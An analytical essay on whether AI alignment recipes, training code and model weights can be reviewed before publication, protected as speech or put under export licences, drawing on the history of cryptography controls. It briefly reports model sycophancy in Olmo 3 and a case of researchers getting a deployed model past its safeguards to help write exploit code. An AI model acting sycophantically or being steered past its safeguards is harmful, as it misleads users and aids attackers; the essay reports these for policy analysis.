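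Clearances would also cause problems. The American laboratories employ many foreign experts, and one of the Reuters sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it.

It also matters who reviews the research, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and could exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal the security flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers it tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the underlying mathematics. Under the 1981 proposal, the President's science adviser would have appointed most of the appeals committee. According to Landau, the committee's decisions would not have bound the NSA, but authors could have taken their complaints to someone outside the agency.

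### Review of alignment recipes

None of the reported proposals concerns alignment recipes, and it is unclear whether the same approach would work for them. In 1982, Wallerstein was sceptical about copying the cryptography scheme in other sciences. Cryptography had very few researchers, very few troublesome papers, and a reviewing agency that used the subject every day and understood it thoroughly, advantages the other sciences lacked.

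Alignment research is also spread across many groups, so a government could not cover the field with a few requests. Ai2 and Hugging Face publish post-training recipes, small teams like Maiya and colleagues publish parts of them, and laboratories in China and elsewhere develop their own. The work doesn't require a frontier model or a large budget.

Reviewers would also have trouble knowing which papers to stop. An attack on a cipher either works or it doesn't, and experts can list the products that use the cipher. But a recipe's effects depend on the model it is applied to, which may not exist yet. Even the people who write recipes can be surprised by the effects. Outsiders found the likely cause of Olmo 3's sycophancy only by repeating part of its training. A government reviewer working from a manuscript under a deadline is unlikely to do better, so $r$ would be low.

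The burden of compulsory review would also fall mainly on American universities and non-profits, whose models are generally less capable and whose openness has done the most for outside research. The leading American companies already keep most of their recipes secret, so a reviewer would have little to hold back, and foreign laboratories would be out of reach. For recipes in general, compulsory review seems likely to do more harm than good.

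Narrower review is easier to defend. A funder could ask to see only work on a specific danger, such as training data about biological weapons, and adopt the NSF's 60-day limit from 1980. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the author could publish. Someone would still have to say in advance which subjects are covered. Hellman asked the NSA for that information and didn't get it.

### Voluntary restraint since GPT-2

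AI developers have mostly reviewed themselves. The best-known example of doing so in stages is still OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. In February, OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, it gave some outside researchers access to study possible misuse and ways to detect the model's writing. When it released the last version, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

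The Brown University students had published their copy in August, so OpenAI's restraint delayed public access to such a model by about six months. It is hard to say how much that delay helped. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the lack of known misuse might mean that it was harmless, that few people tried to misuse it, or that nobody noticed. But the procedure was sensible given what OpenAI knew. Each stage gave it a chance to stop before the next one, and it eventually released everything.

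Others have used parts of the same approach. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. O'Brien et al. and Maiya et al. published most of their work and withheld only the parts they considered dangerous.

The largest companies have kept their training recipes secret. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety, and set no date for publishing them. Such indefinite secrecy differs from the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, though companies can defend both policies by citing safety.

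### Safety as a reason for commercial secrecy

A company that profits from keeping its methods secret is tempted to describe the secrecy as caution. Academics, however, are biased toward publishing. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, as saying that researchers with a breakthrough aren't neutral because they want people to know about it. Hellman similarly recalls that during the dispute with the NSA he stopped asking what was right and followed his ego, though he says he would have done most of the same things anyway.

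Outsiders cannot know a company's motives, and with GPT-4 the two reasons both favored withholding. It is more useful to look at what the company withholds. An attack on an internet standard has little value as a product, and publishing one would have brought Anthropic or OpenAI considerable scientific prestige. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for their silence in December 2026, although both companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

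Withholding recipes is harder to excuse. The settings that make a model better at long tasks are valuable to competitors and possibly to attackers, so a company could honestly withhold them for either reason. Developers also use examples of harmless questions that a model should answer to prevent needless refusals, and these are of little use to an attacker. A company that withholds those examples too is probably protecting its business or avoiding the work and embarrassment of publishing them. It has the right to do so, but it shouldn't get credit for safety.

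A developer that wants people to believe it is withholding research for safety reasons can name the danger and say what would have to change before it published. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the natural condition is that most of the internet has moved to the new standards, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not committed to it. They could also let others check their account later, as Anthropic already does for software flaws by publishing hashes. A public hash would reveal roughly when the companies made these discoveries, which they want to keep private, but they could leave a dated copy of the findings with an independent institution that would publish it after the migration.

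## Whether recipes, code and model weights are protected speech

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold their cryptographic discoveries. If the US government instead ordered researchers to get permission before publishing an alignment recipe, the researchers could challenge the order under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. The amendment covers scientific papers, and appeals courts have applied it to some computer programs. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights.

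### When a licence to publish is unlawful

A prior restraint stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A licence requirement can be a prior restraint even if officials grant most applications, because they can delay or refuse work they dislike, and applicants may censor themselves to stay in favour.

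The presumption isn't absolute. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for a licensing scheme:

1. The restraint may last only for a brief, specified period.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the work, and must prove its case there.

Judges disagree about whether the third safeguard applies to every scheme. The rules must also limit the grounds on which officials can refuse. Separately, the government may be able to block a publication that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. In 1971 it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

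The government can also restrict speech without a licensing scheme, and then the test depends on its target:

| What the rule targets | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| What the speech says (strict scrutiny) | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| What something does, with a side effect on speech (intermediate scrutiny) | The rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to expression and restricts no more speech than necessary |

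Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. They often survive intermediate scrutiny. Much of the argument over code and weights is therefore about which test applies.

### Bernstein's case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, which computes an irreversible fingerprint of a message. The government restricted exports of encryption programs but not of hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

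He wanted to publish a paper containing the mathematics, two short C programs, and instructions in English. The programs left out the hash function, so they couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one. In June 1992 he asked the State Department, which licensed arms exports, whether the rules covered his work. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, and in October 1993 it said the same of everything he had submitted, including the paper. Posting a file online could count as exporting it, so he needed a licence to share his work with other researchers.

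Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June, the State Department told him that its rules had never covered the paper, only the programs and instructions. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing requirement for encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. She wrote that Snuffle deserved protection "not because it enables encryption, but because it is itself speech". By the same reasoning, an alignment recipe wouldn't gain protection by making models safer.

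The Clinton administration had just moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. It said the new rules controlled software for its "functional capacity", not for any information it conveyed. A printed book of source code generally needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. Patel struck these rules down too, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. She put her order on hold while the government appealed.

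The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges sided with Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion found that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited them. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The scheme therefore lacked the first two *Freedman* safeguards.

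Fletcher also had to explain why source code counts as speech. She wrote that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code differs from other writing because it can make a computer act without telling anyone anything. Fletcher answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs. She added that code would not lose its protection even if it did directly control a machine, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and those commands would still be speech.

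The opinion was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher left open whether object code deserves the same protection, and the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought people mostly use source code for purposes other than expression. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to Bernstein's own academic work. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), the third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

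The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel that September and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), he describes a hearing at which a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. Patel dismissed the claim against the Commerce Department in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he could not show that the rules threatened him. She dismissed the claim against the State Department that October, as LWN, a technology news site, reported.

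The government made three concessions, over the paper in 1995, the rules in 2000 and their enforcement in 2002. Each made publishing easier, but the last two also helped the government avoid a binding appellate ruling. A future government could avoid a ruling on AI in the same way, by exempting whichever researcher sues.

### What code says and what it does

Peter Junger, a law professor, had held back his own work for fear of breaking the export rules. He lost in a federal court in Ohio, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code as an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". In comments published by LinuxSecurity, Junger explains that his case became the leading one on programs as speech because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in the Bernstein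 case.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that this reasoning, which treats an object as speech because people can learn about the object from it, would cover almost anything. For example, people can learn how a padlock works by examining it, and how to rob a bank by watching a robbery.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. It accepted that the program's source code was speech covered by the First Amendment but upheld an order against distributing it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

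*Corley* and the withdrawn Bernstein opinion can be reconciled because they concerned different kinds of restriction. Bernstein challenged a licensing system that let officials refuse permission for almost any reason, while in *Corley* a court enforced an existing law against a particular program. A government that wanted to restrict dangerous AI code would therefore do better to define the danger in a law than to make every researcher apply for a licence.

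### From a paper to a dataset

A paper describing an alignment recipe has the strongest claim to protection. The State Department gave up trying to require a license for Bernstein's paper after he sued, and the Ninth Circuit panel thought his English instructions were even closer to the heart of the First Amendment than his programs. When the government argued that code was different from other forms of expression, it included recipes and how-to manuals among those other forms.

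Instructions can still lose some protection. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) notes that appeals courts have given the government considerable leeway to punish people who spread instructions for evading taxes, making illegal drugs or committing murder for hire. A detailed guide to removing a model's safeguards is closer to those cases than a paper on teaching a model to refuse is. But punishing someone who helps criminals is different from requiring every researcher to submit manuscripts for review before publication.

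The written principles in a recipe have a similarly strong claim to protection. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating what such documents contain would raise First Amendment problems. The principles are ordinary prose about how a model should behave, though a developer also uses them to train it. They resemble Fletcher's example of spoken commands, because the same English sentences both express an idea and help control a machine.

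People can read training code, and it often specifies details that a paper leaves out, such as when to stop training. The reasoning in Junger's case fits it well, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms. But Snuffle was an incomplete illustration, whereas a useful training recipe has to work. Much AI code is also in Python, which users can run without separately translating it into object code. That weakens Fletcher's first answer to the government, though not her second. Under *Corley*, the government would have its best chance against a ready-made tool for removing safeguards, because the tool's main purpose is to remove them and a paper could explain the same idea.

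A dataset is harder to classify. The preference data for Ai2's Olmo 3 consist of readable requests and answers, but language models wrote most of the answers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's output isn't well understood as one person communicating with another. On that view, a machine-written answer may not be anyone's speech.

The people who choose the answers may have a better claim to protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that this editorial right covers selecting training data, setting alignment objectives and shaping guardrails. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, in which case it would matter less that a machine wrote the answers.

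But people mostly use a training dataset by feeding it to a program, and someone who reads the dataset may not see its effects, as with Olmo 3's sycophancy. A court could reasonably decide that the government may regulate such effects without regulating what the answers say. Datasets therefore probably have weaker protection than training code, although a small set of examples that people wrote to illustrate good behaviour could have a stronger claim than a large set generated automatically.

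### The dispute over weights

Finished weights are furthest from ordinary speech. Civil-society groups and academics had warned the government that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024) responded in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that Bernstein's case shows only that being code doesn't disqualify something from being speech, not that all code is speech. Rozenshtein thinks courts should protect code when people use it to communicate and its expressive role outweighs its functional one.

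Weights fail this test, in his view. A typical model has billions of them, and even an expert cannot tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can use them to produce answers. He compares weights to object code, which programmers rarely read. Rozenshtein and two other scholars, whom Paradis quotes, add that no human writes a model's weights, because a training process produces them.

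Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A rule on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game by calling it object code. But most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

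Paradis makes the strongest case on the other side, and would reverse part of the order from paper to weights by protecting weights more than algorithms. He treats algorithms as instructions, which usually get weaker protection, and a language model's weights as data that encode a vast collection of human speech. People selected that speech to make the model represent the world in a certain way. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He argues that if the original speech and the selection both deserve full protection, so do the weights, and a law restricting their distribution should face strict scrutiny.

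Paradis also doesn't think it matters that nobody can read a model's weights. He notes that a compact disc is unreadable without a player, and that the First Amendment protects instrumental music even though it has no literal meaning. The disc comparison is the weakest part of his case, because a disc plays back a recording that somebody made, whereas a model can write a reply that nobody composed and that its developer tried to prevent.

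His point about selection is more persuasive, especially for post-training, where a developer deliberately chooses how the model should answer. But the government might restrict a model's weights because the model can find ways into power companies' computers, regardless of the opinions the developer trained into it. A court that accepted this as the real reason would probably apply the more lenient test from *Corley*.

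Rozenshtein's argument is strongest for a finished model that millions of people want to use. It is weaker for checkpoints like those Goodfire used to trace lost refusals, because few people would want an early checkpoint except for research. Rozenshtein considers whether weights deserve protection as scientific data, but replies that people primarily use them to run models. That reply is weaker when most users are researchers studying how a model changed. Kerr's padlock example is still a problem, because being able to learn from an object doesn't make the object speech. But a court would be much more sympathetic to a paper published with its checkpoints than to a commercial release.

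### Building the safeguards into a licence

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes including First Amendment protections in any licensing system for them so that the government can act before the courts settle the question. This is sensible, because the protections would burden the government relatively little if courts later decide that weights are not speech, and could keep the licensing system from being struck down if they decide that weights are speech.

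To meet the requirements in Bernstein's case, Congress could define the dangerous abilities that justify refusing a licence, give the agency a fixed deadline, and let applicants go straight to court. If the third *Freedman* safeguard applied, the agency would also have to prove the danger in court. It could do this for finished weights with tests of how well the model carries out an attack, but it would struggle to do so for a recipe, whose effects are much harder to predict. A licensing system that respected the safeguards would therefore probably have to approve most recipes.

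*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety rules as templates for licensing AI models. These rules cover products that can fail or hurt people, so they suit model weights better than papers. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic about federal regulation, concluding that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

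No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on source code either. *Junger* and *Corley* bind only courts in the Sixth and Second Circuits. Neither circuit includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, or Washington state, where Ai2 is based. The withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion would have applied in both states.

A ruling also requires a plaintiff with the right to sue. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked in 2026 who outside the laboratories could bring such a case, and which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. An academic who wanted to publish a recipe with a few small checkpoints might be a good plaintiff for the same reasons Bernstein was. The government might also respond as it did to Bernstein, by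 promising not to enforce its rules against that academic.

All of this is American law, so a ruling for publishers would not help a researcher in China, where, according to Paradis, officials audit both a model's training data and its answers. It could still protect an American who publishes for readers abroad. The Ninth Circuit panel held that cutting Bernstein off from foreign readers burdened his own right to speak, whatever rights those readers had.

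## Export licences for encryption and for AI models

Bernstein challenged export controls, which the United States has long used to keep software and technical knowledge from foreigners. In June 2026 the government used these controls to bar foreigners from two AI models, and within hours nobody could use either model.

### How an export licence works

Three US departments share responsibility for export controls, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025). The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of the items it controls. An exporter looks up its product on the list and checks whether sending it to the destination country requires a licence. If it does, and there is no exception, the exporter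 has to apply for one. Officials often announce in advance whether they will presume approval or denial. Even an unlisted American product may need a licence if the buyer or the intended use worries the government.

If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, US law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign for this purpose, so two engineers from the same country doing the same job can have different rights to open a file.

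Published material is mostly exempt from the Commerce Department's export controls. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to these controls once the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption also covers sending a manuscript, an algorithm or a computer-readable dataset to a journal's reviewers, at home or abroad, if the author intends to make it public. Most of an alignment training recipe is material of this kind. The exemption excludes some encryption software, and it also excludes files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

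A researcher may need a licence to send controlled technology privately to a trusted colleague in London, but generally doesn't need one to post it publicly. The exemption for published material is sensible when the knowledge is already public, because a licence requirement can't make it secret again. But it also means that someone who holds secret technology can usually end the control by publishing it.

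### Encryption as a munition

For most of the dispute, encryption software was on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. A 1992 agreement made permission easy to get for software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, whose browser was the most popular of the mid-1990s, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Many Americans also used the weaker version because it was easier to obtain. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

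Individual programmers were harder to control than Netscape. Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, partly because he feared that Congress was about to demand access to encrypted messages. He released it in June 1991, other people put it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason.

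By then, anyone could buy PGP's source code as a book, which MIT Press had published in 1995 in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Officials were reluctant to require export licences for books. In 1994 they had let an engineer named Phil Karn export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but had refused a licence for a floppy disk containing code printed in the same book. PGP's supporters exploited this distinction. In 1997 they shipped the code of a new version to Europe as 12 printed volumes of more than 6,000 pages. By the organisers' account, over 70 volunteers spent more than 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors. This produced a working program without anyone exporting the code electronically.

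Foreign companies wrote their own encryption too. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of them used strong ciphers. American companies cited such figures as evidence that the controls only shifted sales to foreign competitors.

### The reforms of 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) says this happened once it became clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. But the administration still required licences for strong products and kept encryption software out of the usual exemption for published material, which is the origin of the exception still in the rule.

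The larger change came in January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers abroad, other than foreign governments. They could sell retail products to foreign governments as well. Embargoed countries remained off limits. Source code that anyone could download needed no review, and the exporter only had to send officials a copy or the web address. According to the rule, in the Federal Register (2000), this was partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software. The further relaxation in July let companies sell to any customer, including governments, in the European Union and eight other countries.

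Commerce kept simplifying the rules for another two decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed export controls on mass-market programs that were publicly available in object code. BIS reasoned that controlling these programs achieved nothing, because no rule stopped anyone from making them public and anyone could then download them. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) quotes the conclusion that removing them "will have no effect on export control policy". BIS still required people to notify officials about public source code, but since 2021 this requirement has applied only to non-standard cryptography.

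### What the delay was worth

Export controls did not make strong encryption unobtainable, since foreigners could get it throughout the 1990s. For an intelligence agency, though, it may have been enough to keep strong encryption out of the products most people used. An agency reading foreign communications benefits whenever a target uses weak encryption or none, and most people, generally including officials, soldiers and criminals, use whatever comes with their software. PGP was free but hard to use. In 1999 Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with it, and only a third did so correctly. On this view, 805 foreign encryption products did the agency little harm because few people installed them.

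Delaying the spread of strong encryption can also be useful even if export controls later fail. If the NSA read a foreign ministry's messages in 1994, it had already used what it learned by the time the ministry bought better encryption in 2001. The agency also gained time to develop other methods, such as breaking into computers to read messages before they were encrypted. This is a good argument in principle, but the records are secret, so outsiders can't judge how much the intelligence was worth.

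It is also unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. The share of pages loaded over encrypted connections in the Firefox browser did not reach half until January 2017, 17 years after the reforms. Website owners had to pay for certificates and set them up, and for many years most saw no reason to bother. Some of the delay in the 1990s that looks like the success of export controls must have come from the same indifference.

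The weaker products created a danger that outlasted the rules. To satisfy the government, designers of the protocol that secures web connections had included "export-grade" options, one of which had websites use a 512-bit RSA key. Such a key is far weaker than its length suggests, because attackers can find it by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. After 2000 hardly anyone needed this option, but software makers left it in for compatibility.

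In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on export-grade encryption. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as the wireless router in a café, could alter a browser's opening message to request this encryption. A website that still supported it would reply with a weak key. The browser should have rejected a key it had not asked for, but bugs in software from Apple, Google and Microsoft made many browsers accept it. The attacker could then work out the private key in a few hours, with about $100 of rented computing, and read the traffic. More than a third of the servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's own public website. Two months later, another group announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different export-grade option, which affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

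The government had meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but by 2015 anyone with an unpatched phone could be a victim. Nobody in 1992 would have counted this among the policy's harms, and it would be hard to quantify even now.

The intelligence argument does not carry over well to alignment recipes. Keeping most people on weak software helps an eavesdropper because every extra message it can read is useful. The harm people fear from AI comes mostly from the few who are determined to cause it, and the people who could use a post-training recipe are specialists who will look for one. The encryption controls never stopped Zimmermann's volunteers, and a control on recipes would have to stop their modern equivalents.

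### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The first American export control on model weights came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described new controls on advanced chips and on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule on weights applied to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, counting pretraining and post-training. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide, explains that a developer would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad. Officials would have presumed approval for companies based in the United States or a short list of allied countries, and denial for all others. Exceptions would have removed the need for a licence in many cases involving allied countries.

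Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model. BIS also adjusted the threshold so that it would not control closed models weaker than what people could already download. If $C_{\text{open}}$ is the number of operations used to train the most advanced published model, a closed model trained from scratch needed a licence only above

$$\max(10^{26},\; C_{\text{open}})$$

A company might also take a published model, train it further and keep the result private. By ArentFox Schiff's account, that model escaped the rule unless the extra training exceeded

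$$\max(2.5 \times 10^{25},\; 0.25\, C_{\text{open}})$$

If someone had published a model trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the main threshold would have risen to the same figure, and the threshold for further training to $10^{26}$. Post-training Olmo 3 took nine days, about a fifth of the time spent on the earlier stages. If the operations were in the same proportion, a company could have applied a similar recipe to the best open model and exported the result without a licence. Even at a generous $10^{15}$ operations a second for each processor, Olmo 3's whole training run would have come to about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a twentieth of the $10^{26}$ threshold.

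According to the text archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also covered weights that foreigners produced or fine-tuned abroad in data centres equipped with chips under American export controls. But it covered only weights, so it did not stop someone who had worked out how to train a model well from explaining the method to anyone.

Gomes calls the exemption a paradox because it left most open-source development outside the rule. The exemption is easier to defend as a recognition of a licence's limits. A company with closed weights knows who has copies and can refuse to send more, so a licence gives officials some control. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer decide who gets them. The floating threshold also kept the rule from restricting American companies' sales of closed models that were worse than a free download. The threshold's weakness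 was that a single open release, by anyone in the world, could remove the control from a whole class of closed models.

The AI Diffusion Rule was never tested, because the Trump administration abandoned it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not address whether controlling model weights was possible. The law firm Steptoe (2025) notes that BIS promised a replacement and stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime.

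### The June 2026 directive

Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a much broader restriction by letter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials.

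On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. On June 26, Commerce let a list of American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. Commerce dropped the licence requirement completely in a letter of June 30, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1.

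Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. These letters suit an emergency because they need no new regulation or public notice, but for the same reasons other developers can't tell what would bring them a similar letter.

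The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The essay's main objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer, not the weights or code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

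The government could reply that people can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet showing someone object code is not a deemed export under the rules. This reading of the rules seems right, though distillation can be much more practical than the comparison implies. The essay's suggestion that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published material is less convincing, because Anthropic sold access to the models and kept the weights secret. A legal-technology company sued on June 23, but Commerce dropped the requirement a week later, much as it had loosened the encryption rules before the rehearing in Bernstein's case.

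*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the best case for the government. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. The damage from a mistaken suspension is largely reversible, but the damage from a cyberattack may not be. Anthropic also used the time to train a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it interrupts harmless programming work more often.

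But the suspension appears to have kept very little from attackers. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but others can repeat the test. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* adds that the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although British testers had seen it complete a simulated attack on a company network. The order also took Mythos away from the partners who were using it to find and repair flaws.

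The episode still showed that the government can stop the use of a hosted American model anywhere in the world within a few hours, and restore it just as easily, because every request goes through the developer's servers. It may not even need a licence requirement. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and at first did so. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, it could not have complied with a letter sent on June 12.

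Customers abroad noticed how quickly access could disappear. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could run it on their own hardware, free of borders. They think such restrictions push foreign governments and companies towards Chinese open models. The release is evidence only that a substitute was ready, since Z.AI must have built the model long before the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that barring foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, because many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The order would still have disrupted any laboratory that tried to comply without shutting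 everything down.

### What a licence could do about a recipe

An unpublished recipe is somewhat like a closed model. If Commerce put certain post-training methods on its list, a company would need a licence to send them to an office in London or explain them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. This could slow the spread of methods that only a few leading laboratories know. The licence requirement would be much harder to enforce than the June directive, because people can use a recipe without going through the developer's server, and engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

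The control would also apply to some of the most careful ways of sharing a recipe. A developer might need a licence to let British government researchers study its training data in confidence, but would not need one to put the same data on a public website. Part of the exemption lets authors who intend to make their work public send it to researchers doing fundamental research before publication, but this doesn't help a developer that wants outsiders to check a recipe it never plans to release.

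Once the developer publishes the recipe, the exemption removes it from Commerce's control. The department could rewrite the exemption, as it has for encryption and gun files. The gun rule is a useful model because it applies to files ready to load into a machine, not to general knowledge about guns. A similar rule might cover working software for removing a model's safeguards but not a paper about how safeguards fail. It would be narrower than the old encryption rules and easier to defend in court, but people who understood the paper could recreate the software.

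Most of a recipe could be exported in print even under the restrictions that Zimmermann's supporters had to get around, because its principles, settings and training code would fit in a book. At one page per example, the 2.15 million ordinary chat examples behind Olmo 3 would fill about 350 times as many pages as the PGP volumes. But nobody would need to print them, because a foreign group with the instructions and a capable model could generate its own set.

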